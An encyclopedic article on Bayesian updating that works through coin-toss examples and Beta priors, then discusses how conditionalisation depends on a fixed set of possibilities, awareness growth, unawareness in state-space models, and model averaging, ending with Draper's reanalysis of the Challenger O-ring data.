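# Bayesian updating, fixed ontologies and model uncertainty

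## How Bayesian updating works

Bayesian updating is a method for revising beliefs in light of evidence. A person using it gives each rival hypothesis a number for how strongly she believes it, works out how probable each hypothesis makes the evidence, and shifts belief towards the hypotheses that make the evidence more probable. Statisticians use the method to estimate quantities from data, and philosophers study it as a theory of rational belief. It is named after Thomas Bayes, a clergyman whose essay on the subject reached the Royal Society of London in 1763, after his death. Stigler (1986), in *Laplace's 1774 Memoir on Inverse Probability*, credits the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace with the first widely read presentation of the idea. Rescorla (2024), in *Bayesianism*, traces the modern form to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who worked independently at about the same time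 in the early twentieth century.

Bayesian updating redistributes belief among hypotheses that someone has already stated. Philosophers and statisticians disagree about whether the same theory can also cover where those hypotheses, and the categories that describe them, come from.

### Credences and possibilities

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. It differs from an objective chance, which is a feature of the world. In Rescorla's example, a coin's chance of landing heads is 0.3, but Mary thinks the coin is fair, so her credence in heads is 0.5.

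Credences are assigned to propositions about a sample space, which is the set of all possibilities, exactly one of which is actual. For two tosses of a coin, the sample space has four members: heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads and tails-tails. A proposition corresponds to the set of possibilities in which it is true, so "the first toss lands heads" corresponds to the first two of the four. The propositions that have a credence form an algebra, which means that if two propositions belong to the collection, so do their negations, their conjunction and their disjunction. With four possibilities, there are at most sixteen propositions.

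Bayesians hold that credences should obey the axioms of probability, a requirement philosophers call probabilism. No credence should be negative, the whole sample space should have credence 1, and if A and B cannot both be true, the credence in "A or B" should be the sum of the credences in A and in B.

### Conditionalisation and Bayes's theorem

Probabilism governs credences at one time. The rule for changing them is conditionalisation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks it into steps that anyone can carry out by hand. Suppose a person suspects that a coin has a bias but does not know in which direction. She has credence 1/3 in heads-heads, 1/3 in tails-tails, and 1/6 in each of the mixed results. She then learns that the first toss landed heads. She drops the two possibilities that begin with tails to zero. The remaining two, at 1/3 and 1/6, add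 up to only 1/2, so she doubles both, to 2/3 and 1/3. Heads-heads was twice as credible as heads-tails before the evidence and is still twice as credible after it. In symbols, with E for the evidence and H for any hypothesis:

new credence in H = P(H given E) = P(H and E) / P(E), provided P(E) is not zero.

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, split the rule differently, into two parts. A person becomes certain of what she has learned, and all her credences conditional on it stay the same. They also note that the rule is for cases where she learns that a proposition she had already considered is true.

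Bayes's theorem is a formula for the conditional credence:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E).

P(H) is the prior, the credence in the hypothesis before the evidence. P(E given H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The result on the left is the posterior, the credence after the evidence. Rescorla illustrates the theorem with a disease that afflicts 2.5% of a population and a blood test that is wrong for 5% of people with the disease and 5% of people without it. For a man who tests positive, the prior is 0.025 and the likelihood is 0.95, which multiply to 0.02375. The probability of being healthy and testing positive is 0.975 × 0.05 = 0.04875, so the total probability of a positive result is 0.0725. Dividing 0.02375 by 0.0725 gives a posterior of about 0.33. The man probably does not have the disease, although the positive result has made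 it about thirteen times as probable as before.

Bayes' theorem follows from the axioms of probability, and nobody disputes it. Conditionalisation is a norm about how credences at one time should relate to credences at a later time, so it needs its own argument.

### Why conditionalise

The older arguments concern betting. They start from the assumption that a person with credence 0.75 in a proposition will pay up to $75 for a bet that returns $100 if it is true. If she also has credence 0.30 in its negation, which violates the probability axioms, she will pay up to $30 for a bet that returns $100 if the proposition is false. She can then spend $105 on the two bets and will collect $100 whether or not the proposition is true. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the idea to a passing remark by Ramsey.

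The version for conditionalisation needs bets at two times. Suppose the person with the two-toss credences above plans to have credence 1/2 in heads on the second toss if the first lands heads, where conditionalisation requires 2/3. A bookmaker who knows her plan sells her a bet for $8 that pays $12 if both tosses land heads, with a refund if the first lands tails. She thinks the price is fair because it is two-thirds of the prize. She also takes an even bet of $1 that the first toss lands heads. If it lands tails, she gets her $8 back and loses $1. If it lands heads, she wins $1, and the bookmaker then pays her $6 for a promise of $12 if the second toss lands heads, which is a fair price at her new credence of 1/2. The two $12 payments cancel, so she has paid $8 and received $7, and again loses $1.

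*Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* credits the first such demonstration to Paul Teller, who attributed it to David Lewis. It also notes that the bookmaker can exploit only someone who follows a rule fixed in advance, not someone who picks new credences after the evidence arrives. Gallow (2019), in *Diachronic Dutch Books and Evidential Import*, observes that the theorems also need assumptions about which evidence the person might acquire. Many philosophers find it odd that the case against a set of beliefs should rest on losing money.

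Accuracy arguments don't involve money. They treat a credence as an estimate of a truth value, 1 for true and 0 for false, and measure its error. One common measure, the Brier score, is the sum of the squared differences between credences and truth values. The credences of 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation score 0.1525 if the proposition is true and 1.0525 if it is false. Credences of 0.725 and 0.275, which sum to 1, score 0.15125 and 1.05125, so they have less error in both cases. For every set of credences that breaks the axioms, some other set has less error in every case.

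The usual argument for conditionalisation, due to Hilary Greaves and David Wallace, is that a person should expect, by her present credences, that a plan to conditionalise will leave her closer to the truth than any other plan. This argument from expected accuracy supports *planning* to conditionalise, but showing that one must carry out the plan takes a further premise. Pettigrew and Briggs (2018), in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, sought a stronger argument, that failing to plan this way is inconsistent and not merely a poor gamble. Nielsen (2021), in *Accuracy-Dominance and Conditionalization*, found a counterexample to one claim in their theorem and looked for a sound replacement. Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson (2024), in *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress*, doubt that accuracy is the only thing of value in belief.

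Still, the arguments together make a reasonable case for the rule in the setting they assume, which includes a fixed algebra and a predetermined list of propositions the person might learn. Whether the arguments also apply to possibilities nobody had considered is a separate dispute.

### A coin with an unknown chance of heads

Most of what follows uses the example of someone who has a coin and knows nothing about its bias. The chance that the coin lands heads on any toss is θ, and each value of θ between 0 and 1 is a hypothesis.

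She needs a prior and chooses a uniform one, which gives equal credence to intervals of equal length. Her credence that θ lies between 0.2 and 0.3 is 0.1, the same as for 0.7 to 0.8. Because θ has infinitely many possible values, no single value gets a positive credence. Her credence in an interval is the area under a curve over that interval, and here the curve is a flat line of height 1. Bayes, in *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances*, made the same choice for an event about which one knows nothing in advance, reasoning that before any trials one has no ground to expect one number of successes over another. The uniform prior meets this condition. For ten tosses, it gives each possible number of heads, from none to ten, a probability of 1/11.

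The coin now lands heads 8 times in 10 tosses. If the chance of heads is θ, any particular series with 8 heads and 2 tails has probability

θ⁸ × (1 − θ)².

This is the likelihood. It is about 0.0067 at θ = 0.8 and about 0.00098 at θ = 0.5, so updating raises the probability of values near 0.8 relative to values near 0.5 by a factor of almost seven.

Multiplying the likelihood by the prior, whose height is 1 everywhere, leaves the curve as it was. The area beneath it is not yet 1, however. Bayes worked out the area in general: 1 divided by the product of the number of tosses plus one and the number of orders in which the heads and tails could fall. Eight heads and two tails can fall in 45 orders, so the area is 1/(11 × 45) = 1/495. Dividing by it gives the posterior:

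495 × θ⁸ × (1 − θ)².

A Beta(a, b) distribution is a curve proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1 − θ)^(b−1), scaled to an area of 1. The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1) and the posterior is Beta(9, 3). For any Beta prior, updating adds the number of heads to a and the number of tails to b, as Lancaster University's *Bayesian statistics* sets out.

What is the probability that the next toss lands heads? If she knew θ, the answer would be θ. Since she does not, she averages θ over the posterior, which means multiplying the posterior by θ and taking the area again. The area under θ⁹ × (1 − θ)² is, by Bayes's formula for nine heads and two tails, 1/(12 × 55) = 1/660. So the probability is

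495 / 660 = 9/12 = 0.75.

The shortcut is that the average of a Beta(a, b) distribution is a/(a + b).

The coin landed heads in 80% of the tosses, but the posterior probability of heads is 75% because the prior still affects the result. Lecture notes from the University of Helsinki describe the posterior average as a compromise between the prior average and the observed frequency. Here the prior average of 0.5 has a weight of 2/12 and the observed frequency of 0.8 has a weight of 10/12. For an eleventh toss, the current posterior becomes the new prior. Another head would update it to Beta(10, 3) and raise the probability of heads to 10/13, about 0.77, while a tail would lower the probability to 9/13, about 0.69.

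Someone with long experience of ordinary coins might instead have started with a Beta(50, 50) prior, which is concentrated around one half. The same ten tosses would have moved her estimate to 58/110, or about 0.53. The difference between the two people's estimates shrinks as data accumulate. After 800 heads in 1,000 tosses, the first person's estimate would be 0.80 and hers would be 0.77.

### What came before the first toss

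The calculation started with a model and an ontology, although it looks as if it began from ignorance. In statistics, a model is a family of probability distributions for the data, usually labelled by one or more parameters, quantities whose values pick out a member of the family. The coin model has one parameter, θ, and one distribution for each value of it. Other models of the same coin are possible, such as one in which the coin is fair. An ontology is the set of kinds of things, variables and categories used to state the hypotheses and the evidence. Here it consists of tosses, heads, tails and a chance of heads.

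To set this up, the person had to decide that a toss has only two outcomes, so she can't record a coin that lands on its edge. She also decided that the chance of heads is the same on every toss, which rules out a coin that wears down or a thrower who gets better at cheating. Finally, she treated the order of the tosses as irrelevant, so the posterior is Beta(9, 3) for any series with eight heads and two tails. That includes eight heads followed by two tails, which would make many people wonder whether something had happened to the coin after the eighth toss.

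Statisticians call predictions exchangeable if they do not depend on the order of the observations. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* (2014) explains, de Finetti proved that every exchangeable way of predicting heads and tails corresponds to exactly one prior over constant chances, and vice versa. Someone who thinks talk of "the coin's real chance" is metaphysics can therefore make the same predictions without it, but she is still committed to treating order as irrelevant, because exchangeability is a property of the predictions themselves.

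The prior was a choice too, and it has had far more attention than the others. Subjective Bayesians permit any prior that obeys the axioms; objective Bayesians want further constraints, such as spreading credence evenly where there is no reason to do otherwise. But even a prior meant to express ignorance depends on the variables used to describe the problem, as Bertrand's paradox shows. Suppose a long needle is thrown across a circle. The probability that the part inside the circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3 if one spreads credence evenly over the needle's angle, 1/2 if over its distance from the centre, and 1/4 if over the position of the midpoint. More data will reduce most differences between priors on θ, as the thousand tosses did, but recording more heads and tails will not add a third outcome to the sample space.

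*The philosophy of statistics* (Lindley, 2000), a statement of the Bayesian view by one of its leading advocates, argued that statistical inference rests on probability alone and that progress therefore depends on constructing a probability model. Richard Price, the friend who sent Bayes's essay to the Royal Society, had already met the problem of constructing one in his appendix to the essay. He imagined a solid with an unknown number of sides. Before the first throw, nobody could name the side that would turn up. The first throw shows only that the solid has that side, so Price held that the calculations must begin with the second, when one can count whether the same side turns up again. Bayes's rule can be applied from then on, but it does not supply the category being counted. The coin's two outcomes, its constant chance and the indifference to order were also in place before any updating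 began. This leaves open where such choices come from and whether updating could ever account for them.

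## Why updating needs a fixed set of possibilities

Tossing the coin more often never gives it a third outcome, and the same holds for every use of conditionalisation. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Conditionalisation gives new credences only to propositions in the algebra, and only in response to evidence that is also in the algebra.
2. Someone with credence 1 that one of her listed hypotheses is true keeps that credence through every update.
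3. A new concept brings propositions that lie outside the algebra.

So a person who gives one of these new propositions some credence is not conditionalising. She may still be acting rationally, and the probability axioms may still constrain what she does.

### Testing the premises

Updating is limited to propositions in the algebra because the formula divides one old credence, P(H and E), by another, P(E). If the person had not assigned a credence to "H and E", she has nothing to divide. Steele and Stefánsson therefore treat awareness growth, which means coming to consider a new proposition, as a revision of the possibility space itself.

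Adding the new hypothesis with credence 0 does not solve this problem, because the second premise implies that no evidence can raise that credence. Call the disjunction of the listed hypotheses L. If P(L) is 1, then P(not-L) is 0. "Not-L and E" cannot be more probable than not-L, so it also has probability 0, and dividing 0 by P(E) gives P(not-L | E) = 0. Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, proves the same thing for any proposition with credence 0 and any evidence with probability above 0. In Romanovskiy's example, a physicist whose credences in the older theories added up to 1 would have had to give general relativity credence 0 when it appeared, and no later observation could have raised that credence.

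Richard Jeffrey's extension of the rule to uncertain evidence has the same limit. The new credence in H is a weighted average of the old credences in H conditional on each way the evidence might have turned out, so if those are all zero, the new credence is also zero.

The third premise is the most open to dispute, because some apparent discoveries are only reminders. Romanovskiy imagines choosing between Surinamese, Indonesian and Italian food and forgetting a nearby Mexican restaurant that he had visited and believed had gone bankrupt. He arguably had a credence about that restaurant all along and was not attending to it. He also lived in Britain for almost a decade before realising that parents there can choose any middle name, because where he came from it is determined by the father's first name. That looks more like a new possibility, although he already had the concepts he needed to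 state it. De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, notes that Patrick Maher and Anna Mahtani have argued that awareness growth is much rarer than most of the literature assumes, or never happens. One way to defend such a view is to treat credences as dispositions, so that a person can have a credence in a proposition she has never thought about. This is plausible for the restaurant, but much less plausible for a nineteenth-century physicist and general relativity, because she had no settled way of responding to a theory she could not have understood.

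### A book that is neither a novel nor poetry

In de Canson's example, a woman receives a wrapped book and wonders about its genre. She thinks it may be a novel or a collection of poems, and she has never heard of short stories. Suppose her credence is 0.6 in "novel" and 0.4 in "poems", but the book is a collection of short stories.

She feels the parcel and finds it is thin. She thinks a novel has a 0.2 chance of being thin and a book of poems a 0.7 chance. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.12 and 0.28, which add up to 0.40, so her new credences are 0.3 in "novel" and 0.7 in "poems". The giver then lets slip that the book contains twelve separate pieces. She gives this a probability of 0.01 if the book is a novel and 0.3 if it is poems, so the products are 0.003 and 0.21, and her credences become about 0.014 and 0.986. Her arithmetic is correct and both pieces of evidence are true, but she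 is now almost certain of something false.

Her two credences always add up to 1, so evidence can lower one only by raising the other, which leaves no credence for "short stories". Unwrapping the book does not help. If the title page reads "Twelve Stories", either her algebra has no proposition for what she sees, or it has one to which she gave probability zero. In the second case, the formula requires dividing by zero.

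Romeijn (2005), in *Theory change and Bayesian statistical inference*, gives the example of a farmer who tells a veterinarian that he has treated his cows with a drug against an infection. The infection rate is 0.2 in treated herds and 0.4 in untreated ones, and the veterinarian gives each hypothesis a probability of 0.5. The first five cows all test positive. Each positive result is twice as probable if the herd is untreated, so the probability of treatment falls from 0.5 to 0.03, and the predicted chance that the next cow is infected rises from 0.30 to 0.39. That chance can never go above 0.4, so even after a thousand positive tests in a row, she would still predict that six in ten of the remaining cows are healthy.

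Romeijn's veterinarian becomes suspicious, investigates the drug and learns that it is a vaccine of unstable quality. If the farmer uses it carefully, it reduces the infection rate to 0.025. If he uses it carelessly, 90% of the cows become infected or appear to be. She assumes that a fifth of farmers are careless, which keeps the average rate for treated herds at 0.2, and divides the remaining 0.03 probability of treatment into 0.006 for careless treatment and 0.024 for careful treatment. Ten more positive tests raise the probability of careless treatment to 0.95 and the predicted infection rate to 0.88. The farmer was telling the truth about the drug, but under the original pair of hypotheses the same fifteen tests would have made her practically certain that he was lying.

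The tests before and after the change are ordinary updates, but the division of 0.03 into two parts is not. Romeijn calls it an external shock to the probabilities. He argues that once a statistician has chosen the hypotheses and the prior, updating determines everything that follows, so the theoretical structure is fixed. New hypotheses amount to new terms in which to make predictions, so he connects this problem with the philosopher Donald Gillies's objection that Bayesianism cannot accommodate a change of language.

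The veterinarian could perhaps have listed careless vaccination from the beginning, but a Bayesian who wants every change of belief to be an update would always have to list every possibility in advance. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, point out that the domain of the probability function would then have to include every possible scientific theory, even those nobody has developed yet. Statisticians seldom face this problem because they usually compare a few models of one well-defined system, but philosophers who apply Bayesian theory to science as a whole do face it. Henderson, Goodman and colleagues (2010), in *The Structure and Dynamics of Scientific Theories*, argue that a higher-level theory can generate the rival hypotheses, though the highest level of their model is fixed in advance.

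### Three ways for a hypothesis to be missing

"She had not considered it" can describe three different situations, and they call for different remedies.

Sometimes a person can state a hypothesis but has given it probability zero. The veterinarian's algebra contained propositions about every possible long-run infection rate, including 0.9, but she had put all her probability on two of those rates. A different prior would have fixed this without any new hypothesis. With the uniform prior from the coin example, fifteen positive tests out of fifteen give a predicted rate of 16/17, or about 0.94. (That prior also gives each exact rate probability zero, but updating can still concentrate probability on values close to 0.9.) Lindley recommended what he called Cromwell's rule, which prevents this kind of omission by reserving probabilities of 0 and 1 for logical falsehoods and logical truths. Following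 the rule would not have told the veterinarian anything about vaccines, though, so she would have predicted the infections well without knowing why they were happening.

In other cases the algebra has no proposition that expresses the hypothesis. Wenmackers and Romeijn describe a food inspector who tests dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20% chance if it does not. All five dishes she tests are positive. This result is 3.2 million times as probable if the kitchen is careless, so if she began with even credences, she should now be almost certain that it is. But even a careless kitchen would produce five positives only about once in 3,000 inspections, and she starts to wonder whether the test strips were contaminated. She had treated "the strip is positive" and "the dish is infected"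 as the same proposition, so none of her possibilities had a positive strip and a clean dish. To include contaminated strips, she needed separate variables for the strip and the dish, because no prior over her original possibilities could represent them.

An unconsidered hypothesis can also be part of a coarser one that already has a credence. The person with the parcel has a credence of 0.4 in "poems" and has never distinguished prose poems from poems in verse. Her 0.4 already covers the possibility that the book contains prose poems. Evidence can raise or lower that possibility along with the rest of "poems", but she has no separate credence in it. Once she draws the distinction, she has to divide the 0.4, and her old credences don't determine whether she should give 0.1 to prose poems and 0.3 to verse, or 0.2 to each. She also has to reconsider her likelihoods. She gave a book of poems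 a 0.7 chance of being thin, which could now be a weighted average of 0.4 for prose poems and 0.8 for verse, with weights of one quarter and three quarters.

De Canson distinguishes having credence zero in a hypothesis from never having thought of it. The two are easy to confuse because updating leaves the hypothesis without support in both cases. A person with credence 0 in "something other than a novel or poems" is certain that it is false, as she might be if the giver had told her so, whereas a person who has never considered it has no opinion about it. If someone then mentions short stories, only the first person has a reason to reject the suggestion.

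### Refinement and expansion

Steele and Stefánsson distinguish two ways in which awareness can grow. In refinement, old possibilities split into finer ones. In expansion, a person adds possibilities that are incompatible with all the old ones. In their example, someone is deciding whether to go to a cinema that shows one foreign film each evening. She considers two languages, French and German, and two genres, thriller and comedy, which makes four possibilities. If she then realises that the language might be easy or difficult, she refines these possibilities by splitting each in two, which makes eight. If she realises instead that the film might be a drama, she expands the original set to six by adding a French drama and a German drama, and she learns that the original four were not exhaustive. A single realisation can also do both.

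De Canson starts from three intuitive kinds, which the book illustrates.

| Kind of growth | What the person comes to consider | Her possibilities afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | The book may be a paperback or a hardback | Paperback novel, hardback novel, paperback poems, hardback poems |
| Internal | Poems may be in prose or in verse | Novel, prose poems, verse poems |
| Lateral | The book may contain short stories | Novel, poems, short stories |

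Orthogonal growth adds a distinction that cuts across all the old possibilities, and internal growth adds a distinction within just one of them. Philosophers generally agree that both are refinements, but they disagree about lateral growth. Steele and Stefánsson treat it as expansion. De Canson, who defends the orthodox Bayesian theory, treats it as refining a proposition, "other", that was there from the start.

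When a refinement splits a possibility into finer ones, they divide its probability between them, so the old propositions can all keep their credences. An expansion adds a possibility to a set whose probabilities already sum to 1, so at least one of them must fall if the new possibility is to have any probability. For example, if "novel" stays at 0.6 and "poems" at 0.4, giving "short stories" 0.1 brings the total to 1.1.

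It can be hard to tell whether a change splits an old possibility or adds a new one, because the answer can depend on the variables in which the person states her hypotheses, and she may be revising those variables at the same time. The veterinarian seems to refine "treated" into "treated carefully" and "treated carelessly". But Romeijn defined his hypotheses by the long-run infection rates they imply, and a sequence of cows with a rate of 0.9 is not among the sequences with a rate of 0.2. The new hypotheses are therefore incompatible with the old one, and the change is an expansion.

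### Can a state space represent unawareness?

Economists have studied a related problem about knowledge, using a state space to model what a person knows. The state space corresponds to a Bayesian's sample space. Each event is the set of states in which it happens, and a person knows an event if it happens in every state she considers possible. In *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) asked whether such a model can represent someone who fails to foresee something. Their example is a person who signs a contract to have a house built without foreseeing that city regulations will forbid the driveway he wants. He does not know about the regulations, and it would be absurd to say that he knows he does not know about them.

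They placed three conditions on unawareness:

- Plausibility: if a person is unaware of an event, she does not know that it has happened, and she does not know that she does not know.
- KU introspection: she never knows, of a particular event, that she is unaware of it.
- AU introspection: if she is unaware of an event, she is also unaware of being unaware of it.

A further assumption, standard in models of knowledge, is necessitation, which means that a person always knows the event containing every state. This amounts to knowing all tautologies.

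These assumptions cannot all hold if anyone is unaware of anything. Suppose a person is unaware of E. By AU introspection, she is also unaware that she is unaware of E. By plausibility, she then does not know that she does not know that she is unaware of E. But by KU introspection, "she does not know that she is unaware of E" is true in every state, so this event is the whole state space. So she does not know the whole state space, which contradicts necessitation.

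Necessitation is an odd requirement for an unaware person, since it means she must know tautologies about things she has never thought of. Dekel and colleagues therefore also tried a weaker assumption, that a person who is aware of an event knows the trivial truths about it, such as that it either happens or does not. The result is hardly better, because anyone who is unaware of one thing is then unaware of everything and knows nothing. All trivial truths are true in every state, so in a state space they are the same event. A person who is unaware of E does not know that event, so by the weaker assumption she cannot be aware of anything.

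They use a variation on a Sherlock Holmes story to show how a model can appear to represent unawareness when it does not. The dog would have barked at a human intruder, and the cat would have howled at a canine one. Neither made a sound, so Holmes infers that nobody came. Watson misses the significance of the silence and still considers all three states possible. He does not know that there was a human intruder, does not know that he does not know, and so on without end, so he looks unaware of the possibility. But in the same model he is aware of the event of being unaware of it, which violates AU introspection.

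The theorem depends on two features of standard models. Every proposition is either true or false in every state, and two propositions that are true in the same states count as the same object of knowledge. Dekel and colleagues suggest giving up the first feature by adding subjective states in which a proposition the person has never thought of is neither true nor false. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, propose a generalised model that allows unawareness among several people. Later versions use separate state spaces, ordered by how rich a vocabulary each one has.

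Others have defended the standard model. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, argues that real unawareness violates necessitation, so necessitation cannot serve as a premise against the model, and offers a revised version that avoids the result. Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, object that the theorem requires the three conditions to hold in every state, including states that serve only to represent what the person considers possible. They prove with a three-state model that unawareness is possible if the conditions have to hold only in the states the model is meant to describe.

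Fritz and Lederman then prove their own impossibility theorem, which does not have this weakness. They assume that anyone aware of "not p" is aware of p, and that anyone aware of "p and q" is aware of both p and q. In a state space, any event E is the same event as "E and a tautology", so a person who is aware of E is also aware of the tautology, and therefore of its negation, the impossible event. The impossible event is the same event as "the impossible event and F" for any event F, so she is aware of every event.

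They respond that the assumption about conjunctions fails for some senses of "aware", which include attending to something, having the concepts to conceive of it, and being able to process it. This seems right for attention, since a person can attend to a complicated claim without attending to each of its parts. It is harder to see how someone could conceive of "p and q" without the concepts needed for p, and conceiving is the relevant sense when a hypothesis is missing because nobody has the concepts for it.

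None of these theorems involves credences, so they do not show that conditionalisation fails. But they make it harder to treat unawareness as a special pattern of credences over an ordinary sample space, because the probability axioms have a counterpart of necessitation. These axioms require credence 1 in the whole sample space, whether or not the person understands everything in it.

### Putting every possible world in from the start

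The best reply to the fixity argument accepts that the sample space is fixed but denies that this is a limitation. On the orthodox view that de Canson defends, the sample space represents what is necessarily true, which does not change when someone has a new idea. David Lewis took its points to be possible worlds, complete ways the world might be. So the space already included a world in which the book contains short stories before the recipient had heard of short stories. She could not distinguish that world from others in which the book contains neither novels nor poems, and awareness growth is gaining the ability to distinguish them.

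This would remove expansion. But besides a sample space, a probability model has an algebra, which contains the propositions a person has credences in and need not include every set of worlds. What the reply means therefore depends on how finely the algebra divides the worlds.

If the algebra already contains every proposition that anyone could ever formulate, nothing lies outside it and the fixity argument fails at its third premise. But then a physicist in 1850 had a credence in general relativity, and in each possible observation given general relativity. Defenders of this reply would have to explain what makes these her credences, rather than others. They could not point to her bets, judgements or reasoning, since she could not have understood a bet on the theory. A prior over all computer programs is an attempt to supply the numbers by a general rule, but the rule would explain how she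 learned only if it were hers. Steele and Stefánsson raise a related worry, that treating a person's possibilities as the set of all possible worlds credits her with a grasp of the full range of possibilities and of how propositions relate to one another.

Suppose instead that the algebra is coarse and becomes finer as she learns, as de Canson proposes. This is much closer to how people think. The recipient of the book would have credences in "novel", "poems" and "other", and on hearing of short stories she would split "other" in two. If her credence in "other" was 0.2, her credence in short stories could be anything from 0 to 0.2 without changing her credences in "novel" and "poems". Conditionalisation does not determine this value, because it only updates credences within a given algebra. So although the sample space stays fixed, conditionalisation does not cover the splitting of "other".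 The person with credences of 0.6 and 0.4 cannot give short stories a positive credence this way, because her credence in "other" is 0, and so is her credence in every part of it.

De Canson also considers a person who is convinced that every book must be either a novel or poems. The orthodox theory counts her as irrational for failing to recognise what is possible. De Canson regards this as an instance of the familiar problem of logical omniscience, not as a new problem about awareness. The familiar problem is that the theory requires people to know all logical relations between propositions. This classification is fair, but it does not show how she could replace her mistaken list of possibilities with a better one.

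Abner Shimony, whom de Canson quotes, instead gave up the idea of one space for all inquiry. He held that each investigation sets up a "local" universe of discourse, and that the probability calculus applies strictly within it. On this view, the veterinarian's two hypotheses are a reasonable place to start, and her first five updates are correct relative to them. But her credence of 0.97 that the herd was untreated is then conditional on one of the two hypotheses being true, and her calculation doesn't give the probability that one of them is.

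## Uncertainty within a model and uncertainty between models

The veterinarian's calculation did not cover the possibility that both of her hypotheses were wrong, and the same gap can arise when statisticians compare models. Their uncertainty about a prediction can have four levels:

- Chance variation is what would remain if they knew the right model and the values of its parameters. Someone who knows that a coin's chance of heads is 0.7 still doesn't know how the next toss will land.
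- Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty, within one model, about the values of its parameters, such as the coin's chance of heads.
- Model uncertainty is uncertainty about which model on an explicit list is right.
- Doubt about the list is uncertainty about whether any model on it is right. If none is the true source of the data, the list is misspecified.

The standard Bayesian calculation handles uncertainty about chance outcomes, parameter values and the choice of model by averaging over each. It has no term for the possibility that the right model is missing from the list being considered, because the probabilities of the listed models always add up to 1.

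### How to average over models

A statistician with several models needs to know how probable each one makes the data. If a model has an unknown parameter θ, that probability is different for each value of θ, so she averages it over the prior:

P(data given M) = ∫ P(data given θ and M) × p(θ given M) dθ.

Here p(θ given M) is the height of the prior curve at θ, and the integral adds up the products over all values of θ. The result is the model's marginal likelihood. The area of 1/495 in the coin example was a marginal likelihood, used there only to scale the posterior.

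Bayes's theorem then applies to models as it does to any other hypotheses:

P(Mₖ given data) = P(data given Mₖ) × P(Mₖ) / [sum over all j of P(data given Mⱼ) × P(Mⱼ)].

With two models, the odds between them change by the ratio of their marginal likelihoods, which statisticians call the Bayes factor.

To predict some quantity y, such as the result of the next toss, she takes each model's prediction and weights it by the model's posterior probability:

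P(y given data) = sum over all k of P(y given Mₖ and data) × P(Mₖ given data).

This is Bayesian model averaging. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) describes it as the optimal method if the listed models include the true one and the priors are correct. It behaves differently when every listed model is false.

### A fair coin or an unknown chance

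The person with the coin began with a uniform prior over θ, the chance of heads. Most coins are close to fair, though, so suppose she now considers two models and gives each a prior probability of 0.5. In the fair-coin model, θ is exactly 0.5. In the unknown-chance model, θ has the same uniform prior as before. She again sees 8 heads in 10 tosses.

| | Fair coin | Unknown chance |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
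| Probability of the observed sequence | 1/1024 | 1/495 |
| Posterior probability | 0.326 | 0.674 |
| Probability that the next toss lands heads | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The posterior probability of the unknown-chance model is 1024/(1024 + 495), or 0.674. The averaged prediction for the next toss is

0.674 × 0.75 + 0.326 × 0.5 = 0.669.

The Bayes factor is only about 2, even though a chance of 0.8, the observed frequency of heads, makes the sequence almost seven times as probable as a fair coin does. The unknown-chance model also allows for chances such as 0.1, which make the sequence nearly impossible, and the marginal likelihood averages over all of them. Possibilities that fit the data badly therefore lower a flexible model's marginal likelihood, without anyone adding a penalty for complexity.

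The same numbers show how much each level contributes to the uncertainty about the next toss. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the variance of the prediction is 0.669 × 0.331, or 0.222. It splits into three parts:

- Chance contributes the average of θ(1 − θ), the variance that a toss would have if θ were known. This is 0.25 for the fair coin and 0.173 for the unknown chance, and the weighted average is 0.198.
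- Parameter uncertainty contributes the variance of θ within each model. This is 0 for the fair coin and 0.0144 for the unknown chance, so the weighted average is 0.010.
- Model uncertainty contributes the variance between the two predictions, 0.5 and 0.75. This is 0.674 × 0.326 × 0.25², or 0.014.

Chance makes up almost 90% of the total, so for a single toss it hardly matters whether she allows for model uncertainty. It matters much more if she wants to predict the proportion of heads in the next hundred tosses. Chance mostly averages out over a hundred tosses, so its contribution falls to 0.002. The other two contributions don't change, because a mistake about θ or about the model affects every toss in the same direction. Model uncertainty then makes up more than half of the total.

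### Treating the best model as the true one

In practice, many statisticians have set the model part of the variance to zero. *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (Draper, 1995) divides a model into a structure, such as the shape of the curve that relates two variables, and parameters whose meaning depends on that structure. Statisticians routinely reported uncertainty about the parameters, but they commonly searched the data for the structure that fitted best and then proceeded as if it were known to be correct. Draper argued that this makes people overconfident, and recommended averaging over several structures instead.

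One of Draper's examples is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986 after a joint in a booster rocket failed. The night before the launch, engineers and managers discussed whether cold weather would affect the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints. The forecast was 31°F, and none of the 23 earlier flights had launched below 53°F. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley later fitted a standard S-shaped curve, the logistic, to the data available that night and estimated a 0.88 probability that the main O-ring in a joint would erode at 31°F.

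Draper repeated the analysis with six models, which differed in the shape of the curve, in whether they included the pressure used in leak tests, and in whether temperature had any effect. The model without a temperature effect had a posterior probability of 0.005. The other five agreed almost perfectly over the range of temperatures at which shuttles had flown, but at 31°F their estimates ranged from 0.54 to 0.97. Averaging left the overall estimate at 0.88 but raised its variance from 0.028 to 0.0473, of which 0.0338 came from within the models and 0.0135 from the differences between them. The 90% interval, which had run from 0.5 to 1, now started at 0.33. The launch looked unacceptably dangerous on either analysis, but the example shows that one model's good fit to the data doesn't rule out others that fit equally well and make different predictions.

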